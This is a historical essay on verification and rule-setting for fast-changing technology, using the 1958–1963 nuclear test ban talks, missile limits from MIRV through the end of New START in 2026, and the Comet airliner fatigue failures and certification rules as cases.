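Seismology was a small field when these questions arose, and had received about $0.7 million a year in national support in the United States. The Berkner panel recommended $18 million a year for improvements, and the government funded a programme on that scale, Project Vela.

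### One set of data, two conclusions

The Soviet delegation refused for months to discuss the new data. When scientists from both sides examined it in Geneva in November and December 1959, they disagreed along national lines. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* follows the argument through the verbatim records.

Each side fitted a formula to the test results, with M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

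American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two formulas differ by only about 0.1 at 20 kt but by 0.55 at 1 kt, because the Soviet formula gives small explosions a stronger signal. American seismologists concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a 1 kt explosion. The Soviet figure was 3,000, and the Conference of Experts had used 10,000.

Much of the gap came from decisions about which readings to keep. Soviet scientists left out readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth's mantle weakens the waves. American scientists insisted on using every reading. Soviet scientists also rejected the American seismographs for not exactly matching the 1958 specification, although no existing instrument did.

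Barth found no evidence in the records that either side argued in bad faith. With so few measurements, competent scientists could defend quite different interpretations, and in every case they defended the one that suited their government's position. Bethe was a partial exception, since the muffling theory he defended hurt the treaty he wanted.

### A limit based on magnitude

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the tests it thought it could monitor. The treaty would cover tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kt. The Americans also wanted around 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. In March the Soviet Union accepted the magnitude limit and a joint research programme but not the number of inspections, and it insisted on a moratorium on tests below the limit.

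This was probably the closest the two sides came to an agreement on underground tests before 1963, and later measurements showed that they had misunderstood the limit. Richards and Zavales give three formulas for converting magnitude into yield:

| Formula | What it describes | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| M = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | American assumption in about 1960 | 19 kt |
| M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada test site, published in 1981 | About 10 kt |
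| M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, published in 1992 | 2.5 kt |

The same number would have restricted Soviet tests about four times as tightly as American ones, because the rock and mantle beneath the Soviet site carry seismic waves better. An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Central Asia and reported that it looked like a 5 kt explosion under Nevada conditions. Latter said he did not accept the claim without more details, but the reported result is roughly what seismologists would now expect.

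A fixed limit in a treaty can thus go wrong even if the technology it covers doesn't change. This one did because the negotiators had picked a quantity that was easy to measure without yet knowing how it related to the one they cared about.

### The end of the moratorium

The talks continued through 1960 and into John F. Kennedy's presidency. In March 1961 the United States still wanted 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. On 28 August the American delegate offered to drop the magnitude limit and ban all underground tests if the Soviet Union accepted more posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union ended its moratorium, and it resumed testing on 1 September.

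The Soviet government blamed its new tests on the Berlin crisis and on France, which was not part of the talks and had been testing since February 1960. But it had obviously prepared the series well in advance, and an American panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the pause. The United States had not even let its laboratories buy cable, in case this looked like preparation to resume testing. It responded with a small underground test on 15 September and resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962.

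New tests again gave mixed evidence on how well seismologists could detect and identify underground explosions. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3 kt device called Gnome in salt in New Mexico. Scientists had expected salt to weaken the signal, but it was stronger than that of the 5 kt Logan test, and stations in Japan and Sweden recorded it. However, seismologists calculated that the explosion was about 130 kilometres deep, when its true depth was about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules that the Soviet Union had proposed, it would have counted as an earthquake.

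Most of the other results strengthened the case for a treaty. Project Vela found that seismometers in deep boreholes separated signals from noise five to ten times better than those at the surface. With better records, the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 also fell from 100 a year to about 40. By the summer of 1962, American officials expected that they would be unable to identify only 10 to 15 events of that size a year in the Soviet Union.

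British officials hoped that countries could monitor a ban from outside Soviet territory. In March 1962 the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* warned American negotiators that Britain might use a joint technical report to support this view. The telegram added that the report showed no significant change in what national detection systems could do.

### Three inspections or eight

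After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both sides changed their positions again. The Soviet Union offered to accept unmanned seismic stations on its territory. In letters to each other, Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev offered two or three.

A simple calculation shows that eight inspections a year would have been much more likely than three to find a secret test. Suppose that twelve natural events a year remain unidentified, that inspectors choose sites at random and that they always recognise a test site. If the Soviet Union conducts one secret test, three inspections have a 23% chance of finding it and eight have a 62% chance. If it conducts three, the chance of finding at least one is 52% with three inspections and 92% with eight.

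Seismologists could improve all these odds by reducing the number of unidentified events, but they could not determine whether a 23% chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev or how much a few secret tests would matter. The Soviet government objected to inspections mainly because it wanted to protect its secrets, so eight foreign visits were worse than three however good the seismometers became.

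### How the 1963 treaty avoided the dispute

In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. One banned all tests and set up an international commission to run a monitoring system and inspections. The other banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and required no international monitoring. The Soviet Union rejected the first because of the inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests.

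On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans made a last attempt at a complete ban and asked for their one seismologist to meet Soviet colleagues, who were all reportedly unavailable. Within days both sides turned to the shorter draft. They initialled the text on 25 July and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

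The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, has five short articles and no provisions for verification, so each country would monitor the others with its own instruments. The treaty also bans any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, so that a country could not bury a bomb just below the surface and count the test as underground.

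The American military chiefs made an extensive underground testing programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Richards and Zavales conclude that it had little effect on weapons development.

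### Whether technology or politics prevented a full ban

The history partly supports the view that technology outran diplomacy. The experts' network lost most of its credibility within five months, and the draft treaties of 1960 to 1962 kept changing as new measurements came in. But these revisions all came from seismology, which was changing because governments had only just begun to fund it, and not from any advance in weapons.

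In 1958, diplomacy moved faster than the science. Governments committed to a network of control posts based on evidence from one explosion, and nobody had a working prototype of a post until October 1960. The moratorium then made it harder to learn more, because the best way to study the signals of nuclear explosions was to carry out more of them. Project Vela included plans for several research explosions, but the two sides could not agree on how to ensure that they did not also serve as weapons tests.

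The opposing view, that a treaty was scientifically feasible but politics blocked it, looks stronger in hindsight. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have at least 100 earthquakes a year that looked like 5 kt explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero. They had learned to compare the waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of the same magnitude. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 1958 network, if built, would have detected events about ten times smaller than the United States was asking for in 1963.

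The negotiators could not have known this. The main paper on surface waves appeared in June 1963, weeks before the Moscow talks. An American panel had estimated in 1962 that tests of up to 10 or 20 kt in loose soil could escape detection by the proposed system, and that such tests would let the Soviet Union study most of the important principles of weapons design. On the evidence of the time, it was reasonable to think this risk unacceptable.

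The evidence that politics delayed agreement is stronger for the treaty that governments did sign. Senator Albert Gore proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in November 1958, and said that the United States could police it alone. Eisenhower offered a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere and the oceans in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected it. Most of what the two sides agreed in 1963 was therefore technically possible more than four years earlier. They also banned tests in space before the first satellites that could detect them were in orbit, so they were willing to accept gaps in monitoring when they wanted an agreement.

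Both governments had domestic reasons to avoid a full ban. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built American weapons, doubted that a full ban was wise. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the Senate would have approved the complete treaty that Kennedy's negotiators offered, even if the Soviet Union had accepted it. They also found no proof that the Soviet government was ever entirely willing to accept inspections on its territory.

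By 1974, better detection should have made a full ban much easier, but the two powers agreed only to limit underground tests to 150 kt. By the formula for the main Soviet test site, that corresponds to a magnitude of about 6.1. Seismologists could by then distinguish explosions from earthquakes down to a magnitude of about 4.5, or little more than 1 kt in the hard rock there. Tests in softer ground were harder to detect, and enforcing a limit requires estimating a test's yield as well as proving that it took place. Still, the limit was more than a hundred times higher than it needed to be for tests at that site to be detected.

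Governments reopened negotiations on a complete ban in January 1994 and adopted one in 1996. One monitoring network that experts proposed for it had about 50 stations, less than a third as many as the 1958 design, yet they expected it to detect smaller events than anyone had thought the larger network could. The treaty has still not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

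## Missiles and the treaties that limited them

In May 1972, nine years after the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. It was their first agreement to limit the weapons aimed at each other. During the negotiations, American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target, so both arsenals could keep growing under the freeze.

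### From the V-2 to the intercontinental missile

Germany began firing V-2 rockets at Paris and London in September 1944. The V-2 had a range of about 320 km. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully flew the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which had a design range of roughly 8,000 km. Range had grown 25-fold (natural logarithm 3.22) in just under 13 years.

doubling time = 12.95 × 0.693 ÷ 3.22 = 2.8 years

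The R-7 flew only about 6,000 km on that flight, and using this shorter distance gives a doubling time of 3.1 years. With either distance, missile range took about three times as long to double as the yield of the largest nuclear explosion did between 1945 and 1954.

Further growth in range then had little military value. No target on Earth is more than 20,000 km away, and missiles would have passed that distance by the spring of 1961 if range had kept growing at the old rate. Planners needed much less range than that. The SALT II treaty of 1979 defines an ICBM as a missile with a range above 5,500 km, the shortest distance between the continental territories of the United States and the Soviet Union.

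| Missile | Date | Range | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 (Germany) | In combat, September 1944 | 320 km | First long-range ballistic missile |
| R-7 (Soviet Union) | First long flight, August 1957 | About 8,000 km | Could reach another continent |
| Polaris A-1 (United States) | On patrol, November 1960 | About 2,200 km | Solid fuel, launch from a submerged submarine |
| Minuteman I (United States) | On alert, October 1962 | Intercontinental | Solid fuel, launch from a protected silo |
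| Minuteman III (United States) | In silos, June 1970 | Intercontinental | Three separately aimed warheads |

Comparing missiles by range leaves out most of what made the later ones more dangerous. Crews needed hours to prepare an R-7, partly because its liquid oxygen boiled away, so they could not leave it fuelled. It launched from a handful of large, exposed pads, each of which a single bomb could destroy. Minuteman crews could launch within minutes because solid fuel stays in the missile for years. Polaris, which depended on a new compact warhead, had little more than a quarter of the R-7's range, but the Soviet Union had no reliable way to find the submarines that carried it.

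Missiles also became more accurate. The typical miss fell from several kilometres for the first ICBMs to a few hundred metres for the Minuteman III. That is very roughly a tenfold reduction in 13 years, or a halving about every four years. Accuracy kept improving after range had levelled off. Greater accuracy also gave missiles a new use, since a warhead that lands within a few hundred metres of a silo may destroy the missile inside.

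### How MIRV escaped the freeze

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage. After the main engines burn out, this stage aims at one target, releases a warhead, adjusts its course and releases the next. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history that draws on declassified American records. Supporters presented MIRVs as a cheap way to increase firepower and as insurance against Soviet defences, because several warheads are harder to intercept than one.

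The first MIRV flight test took place on 16 August 1968. The usual date for the first deployment is June 1970, though Kieninger puts it in 1971 or 1972. Johnson proposed talks on limiting strategic weapons in December 1966, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in May 1972. Even by Kieninger's dates, MIRV went from its first flight test to deployment in less time than the two governments took to reach a signed agreement after Johnson's proposal.

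In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which consisted of a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement that froze missile launchers for five years. A treaty history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) explains that a side could add submarine launchers, up to an agreed level, only if it dismantled older launchers. No inspectors checked the numbers. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, each government used its own intelligence. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, but the images could not show how many warheads a missile carried under its nose cone.

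| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine missile launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Warheads, White House count of June 1972 | About 5,900 | About 3,700 |
| Long-range missiles in September 1990 | 1,672 | 2,338 |
| Warheads in September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each had slightly fewer missiles in 1990 than in 1972, but American warheads had nearly doubled and Soviet warheads had almost tripled. The 1972 launcher and warhead figures come from Kieninger, and the 1990 figures come from data the two governments exchanged for a later treaty, START.

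These warhead counts are only roughly comparable, but the direction of change is clear. The 1990 totals include weapons on bombers, which START counted by special rules. The June 1972 count comes from a letter in which Alexander Haig, an aide to President Richard Nixon, defended the agreement to Ronald Reagan. Haig attributed the 5,900 warheads to the 1,710 American missiles, or more than three each. The Soviet Union had not yet tested MIRVs, but his Soviet total is well above the number of Soviet launchers, so he probably counted aircraft weapons or clusters of warheads that crews could not aim separately.

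### Why neither side pressed for a ban in time

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, saw the problem three years before the signing. In July 1969 he said that if you leave some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*). He wanted both sides to stop where they were, with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences.

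A ban on MIRVs had to come early because only the tests were easy to see. Radar and satellites could track a missile releasing several warheads in flight. Once a country had tested the system enough to trust it, outsiders could not tell which of its missiles carried MIRVs. The United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970, so the opportunity for a ban lasted about two years.

Political delays took up most of that time. Days after the first American test, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks planned for that autumn did not take place. The Nixon administration did not start exploratory talks until November 1969, 15 months after the first test. In June 1969 the United States had flown only seven MIRV tests on ICBMs and planned 21 more over the following year, so a moratorium then would have stopped the test programme a quarter of the way through.

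American officials disagreed about whether they wanted a MIRV ban. At a meeting that month, Nixon asked why MIRV mattered and whether it came down to hitting additional targets. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered, "Targets" (State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*). Defense Secretary Melvin Laird thought one could argue that a ban would benefit both sides about equally. Smith predicted that MIRVs would leave both countries worse off in ten years, because the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads. Nixon called Smith's plan to stop where they were "a gimmick".

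The military also insisted on inspecting missiles on site. Smith asked how much classified information about American warheads this would expose. John McCloy, an adviser who had worked on earlier proposals, recalled that American officials had studied inspections of their own territory and were reluctant in many respects to allow them. The United States had not had to decide because the Soviet Union had refused inspections.

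The two sides finally exchanged proposals in April 1970. Both would have banned deployment. The American proposal would also have banned testing, but not production, and required on-site inspections. The Soviet proposal would have banned production but not testing, with no inspections. Each side's terms suited its own progress, since the United States had nearly finished testing and could have stockpiled the weapon, while the Soviet Union still had to find out how to make it work. Kieninger argues that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added the inspections to make sure that Moscow would refuse.

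It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a more reasonable offer. In an interview published online by the broadcaster WGBH, a member of the American delegation recalled that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a ban on tests, even though the ban would have left the United States ahead. That is second-hand evidence, and Kissinger disagreed. The Soviet negotiators never raised MIRVs in the exploratory talks. According to *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviet Union preferred to limit only missile defences, which would have let it continue modernising its missiles. American policy was still the more immediate obstacle, because Nixon did not let Smith find out whether Moscow would accept a better offer.

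Kissinger saw the gap in the agreement as an advantage. In June 1972 he told senators that it had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where the United States led. He expected the United States to keep that lead even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, about four years after the United States. It then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. In 1969 American arms control officials had predicted that 400 large Soviet missiles could eventually carry 3,200 accurate warheads, or three for every American ICBM.

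By 1973 Kissinger wanted limits. He proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own. He privately called the offer "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected it.

MIRV is therefore a clear case of a weapon developing faster than negotiators could limit it, but it did not surprise them. In January 1967, before anyone had flown a MIRV, State Department experts had proposed a general ban on testing new weapons. The agreement restricted launchers because satellites could count them, much as some AI rules use computing power as a threshold because regulators can measure it. Designers then worked on what the agreement did not restrict. In 1974 the two sides agreed in outline to limit MIRVed missiles, but they then could not settle how to treat American cruise missiles and a new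 Soviet bomber, the Backfire.

### A treaty for defences not yet invented

Negotiators took the opposite approach to missile defences. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. It also banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, whether or not anyone yet knew how to build them. The purpose was to reduce "the pressures of technological change", according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

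An attached text, Agreed Statement D, covered defences using "other physical principles", such as lasers in place of interceptor missiles. If either side created such a system, the two governments would discuss specific limits on it in a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains. The negotiators accepted that they could not describe future weapons, so they agreed on what to do when one appeared.

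Thirteen years later, American officials disagreed about what this meant. President Reagan had begun the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, including weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences that used new physical concepts. Harbour reports that the statement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz and dismayed allies and members of Congress.

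The dispute was over Article II, which defines an ABM system as one for countering strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Supporters of the broad reading took this as a complete list of what the treaty's bans covered. They argued that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the bans already applied to lasers. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the text ambiguous at best and noted that it treats advanced technologies differently from traditional ones.

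On the narrow reading, the definition depends on what a system does, and the word "currently" shows that the list only described 1972 technology. The ban on space-based defences then applies to any system with that function, whatever its technology. Agreed Statement D still has a purpose, because it stops either side from installing a new kind of defence at its permitted fixed sites without first agreeing on limits.

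The narrow reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because a ban on space-based defences that covered only the interceptors and radars of 1972 would have done little to limit new technology. But the drafters left room for the broad reading by defining the system partly by its function and partly by its components. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its programme within the narrow one. Congress then restricted funds for tests that went beyond it, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

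Lamberth and Scharre describe two simpler cases. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas released from projectiles, and Germany got around the wording by releasing chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A later treaty bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whatever their power or other technical features, and has so far worked. A rule based on purpose is harder to evade by changing a weapon's design, although states may argue about intentions. Armies also had less to lose from a ban on blinding lasers than from limits on missile defences.

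The ABM Treaty also did not clearly separate defences against long-range missiles from those against shorter-range ones. In 1997 the United States and Russia tried to define the difference by speed and range, in agreements that never took effect. Interceptors slower than 3 km per second would have been exempt from the treaty's limits if neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 km per second or with ranges above 3,500 km. Each country would still have decided for itself whether faster interceptors complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

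The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. For thirty years neither side had deployed a missile defence in space, but it is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this, since neither had a space weapon ready to deploy.

### Counting warheads

Later treaties on offensive weapons gradually moved from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. At Vladivostok in 1974 the two sides agreed on limits of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. SALT II built on these limits in 1979, though it never entered into force. So that nobody had to look inside missiles, the treaty counted every missile of a given type as having MIRVs once a country had tested that type with them. This probably overstated the number of MIRVed missiles, but outsiders could check which types counted by watching tests. SALT II also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile.

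The START treaty of 1991 set the first overall limit on warheads, 6,000 for each side. It assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more than that number. New START, signed in 2010, instead counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Inspectors could visit bases and count the objects on the front of a selected missile, but the objects could stay covered to hide the details of their design.

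Both treaties were much more lenient with bombers. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A country could therefore have many more weapons available than its official total.

These inspections solved the problem that officials had cited in 1969 as a reason against a MIRV ban. Methods such as covers helped, but the larger change was that Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted foreign inspectors. In 1993 the two countries signed the START II treaty, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. It never came into force, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

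### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, so for the first time in decades no treaty limits the number of American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The multilateral treaties that remain serve other purposes, such as banning nuclear tests above ground and nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed.

Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, says instead that Washington never formally answered and that Russia still promises to observe the limits as long as the United States does. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed February reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six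 months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described the two countries as living without arms control.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused three-way negotiations on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Lewis cites official figures of 3,748 American warheads in 2023, about 4,600 Russian and more than 600 Chinese, and expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030.

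Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The latest available figures are 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, both from September 2022, and an estimated 492 for China in 2025. China would reach about 642 if it loaded every launcher. No country would need to dismantle any weapons, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite, so China would not have to admit inspectors.

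This is close to the 1972 bargain. Lewis acknowledges that it would leave warheads unlimited and would not stop China from moving towards parity. The purpose is to gain time for talks before governments commit to larger forces. If China's buildup continues, Lewis expects the United States to respond first by putting more warheads on its existing missiles, which the 700 limit would allow.

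## Jet airliners and the safety rules they forced to change

Jet airliners entered service in the same decade as the hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile, but their regulators had powers that arms negotiators lacked. A national authority had to approve each design before it could carry passengers, a step called type certification, and could later withdraw that approval. Britain withdrew an approval in April 1954, less than two years after the first jet service began. By the time American airlines started flying jets in October 1958, the US government had rewritten several of its safety rules for them.

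### From the Comet to the Boeing 707

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946 and first flew it in July 1949. The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), started passenger flights on 2 May 1952. The Comet had 36 seats and a speed of 480 mph, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History*. The DC-3, the leading propeller airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at no more than about 180 mph.

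After the Comet's grounding in 1954, airlines had no jets until the Soviet Union introduced the Tupolev Tu-104 in 1956. Its only export customer was Czechoslovak Airlines, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *First Generation Pure Jet Commercial Aircraft on Postcards* (2017). American manufacturers had begun serious work on passenger jets after seeing the Comet fly in 1952. Boeing flew the prototype of its 707 on 15 July 1954, and Pan American put the 707 into service on 26 October 1958, three weeks after a redesigned Comet returned to service.

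### Two doubling times

The DC-3 entered airline service in June 1936, 22.3 years before the 707. The 707 cruised at about 550 mph, 3.06 times as fast as the DC-3 (natural logarithm 1.117).

doubling time = 22.3 × 0.693 ÷ 1.117 = 13.8 years

Airlines also care about how many passengers an aircraft can move in an hour. Multiplying seats by speed gives a rough measure of this, in seat-miles per hour. A DC-3 had 21 seats and a 707 about 140 in a typical layout, so the figure rose from 3,780 to 77,000, a factor of 20.4 (natural logarithm 3.014).

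doubling time = 22.3 × 0.693 ÷ 3.014 = 5.1 years

| Measure | DC-3, 1936 | Boeing 707, 1958 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising speed | 180 mph | 550 mph | 13.8 years |
| Seats | 21 | 140 | 8.1 years |
| Seats × speed | 3,780 | 77,000 | 5.1 years |

The same two aircraft therefore show progress at rates that differ by a factor of 2.7, depending on whether the measure is speed alone or speed multiplied by seats. Speed doubled 1.6 times and seating doubled 2.7 times, so their product doubled 4.3 times. The seat count is the least certain input because airlines fitted out the 707 in different ways. The product's doubling time is 5.6 years with 110 seats and 4.7 years with 180, which in both cases is still shorter than the doubling time for speed alone.

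The Comet was about 120 mph faster than the Douglas DC-7, a propeller airliner that entered service in 1953, but the DC-7 had roughly twice as many seats and could move more passengers per hour. The Comet would therefore have seemed a major advance to a regulator worried about high-speed, high-altitude flight, even though an airline accountant might have considered it a step back.

By either measure, airliners changed more slowly than the weapons of the period. The yield of the largest nuclear explosion doubled about every 11 months from 1945 to 1954, and missile range doubled about every 2.8 years from 1944 to 1957.

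### The losses of 1954

To carry a useful load far enough, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners. At that height, the air pressure in its cabin was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch higher than outside, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Each flight stretched the cabin's skin and then let it relax. Metal that easily withstands a load once may crack after thousands of repetitions, a process engineers call fatigue.

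On 2 May 1953, exactly a year after the Comet entered service, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, and all 43 people aboard died. An Indian inquiry blamed either the storm or the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft in it. On 10 January 1954, another Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba while climbing in good weather, killing 35 people.

BOAC stopped its Comet passenger flights the next day, but the government left the aircraft's certificate in force. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which examined British civil aircraft for certification, looked for the cause. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee thought fire was the most likely explanation. It also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because it had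 no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin. Engineers made many modifications "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested", in the words of the Board's chairman.

The government's Air Safety Board admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory cause, but saw no reason for special restrictions. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped flying Comets immediately, and by 12 April the government had withdrawn the certificate of every Comet.

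During the ten weeks of the first suspension, engineers had fixed many possible faults but had not strengthened the cabin against fatigue. Once a grounded aircraft returns to service, its passengers' safety depends on whether investigators have found the right fault.

### The water-tank test

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a whole Comet cabin by pressurising it repeatedly. Engineers built a tank around the fuselage of a retired Comet, with the wings sticking out through rubber seals, and filled both the tank and the cabin with water.

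Pumps then forced more water into the cabin until the pressure difference matched that of flight, while jacks bent the wings as gusts would. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that this reproduced the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes. Engineers used water because it hardly compresses, so a cabin that fails splits without exploding. If they had used air, the cabin would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, which would probably have destroyed the evidence.

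The test began in early June. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin split open from the corner of a window after the equivalent of 1,830 more. De Havilland had expected the cabin to last for 10,000 flights, but it failed after about 3,060 pressure cycles. Each simulated flight took five minutes, so the test took only about 150 hours of running.

The aircraft lost near Elba had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost near Naples 900, while the aircraft tested in the tank lasted 3,060 cycles. The investigators had two explanations for this difference. First, the tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the stresses of take-off and landing, so one investigator estimated that 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal about 2,500 real flights. Second, fatigue life varies greatly between structures built to the same drawings. When stress is high, the longest-lived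 may survive nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived, and these three aircraft differed by a factor of only 3.4.

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail so early if 3,000 flights was a fair average, but he could not suggest another cause. His objection was reasonable as far as the tank test went, since one specimen cannot show what is typical, but the wreckage provided stronger evidence.

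By the end of August the Royal Navy had recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft, using television cameras to search the seabed. Pieces of the cabin had marked the wings in a pattern that was possible only if the wings were still whole when they were hit, so the cabin had burst first. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows over radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole near the corner of one window.

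The inquiry, led by Lord Cohen, reported on 1 February 1955, less than ten months after the grounding. It concluded that the Elba aircraft's cabin had burst from metal fatigue, because stress around the corners of windows and other openings was too high for the cabin to last long. Investigators recovered very little of the Naples aircraft and could only say that the same explanation appeared to fit. The inquiry found no sufficient reason to doubt the earlier verdict on the Calcutta crash.

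### What the certification tests had missed

British rules required tests of a cabin's strength under high pressure but did not require tests of how many times it could withstand normal pressure. The cabin had to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓ P, where P is the working pressure difference, and its material could not reach breaking point below 2 P. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, had the same standards. De Havilland went well beyond them, designing the cabin for 2½ P and testing sections of it to 2 P.

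De Havilland and the Air Registration Board both believed that a cabin that survived twice its working pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service. Nobody realised that pressure cabins needed anything more until about mid-1952, after passenger flights had begun. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 repeated loadings. De Havilland responded by applying the working pressure about 16,000 times to the front section of a cabin, which had withstood about 2,000 cycles in earlier tests. The section eventually cracked at the corner of a window, but it had lasted so many cycles that the company took the result as proof of an ample margin.

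The result was misleading because engineers had already tested the same section at twice the normal pressure. Investigators at Farnborough estimated the stress at the edge of a window at 43,000 pounds per square inch in normal flight. De Havilland doubted the figure because doubling the pressure should then have produced 86,000, about 30% more than the metal could bear, yet the section had survived. The inquiry's technical advisers explained that metal near its limit stretches permanently, so the stress does not rise in proportion to the pressure. When the pressure returns to normal, the stress there is much lower than before the overload. The test section therefore lasted longer than any cabin in service, because none of those cabins had been overloaded.

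The advisers thought this explained at least part of the difference between 18,000 cycles and 3,060. The test sections also had fewer windows than a real cabin and stiff walls across their ends, which changed the stresses nearby. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin near the corner, which hid the peak at the edge. The company preferred physical tests to finer calculations, which it did not consider reliable. The inquiry accepted that this was good engineering practice at the time and did not blame the company.

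A better-worded rule would not have been enough to prevent the accidents. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that another British requirement already demanded that a disastrous fatigue failure be "extremely remote". The Comet did not meet it, but nobody knew because the fatigue tests had hidden the problem. In the missile treaties, rules based on purpose had been harder to evade than rules based on design. The British requirement had the right purpose, but regulators had no reliable way to measure whether an aircraft met it.

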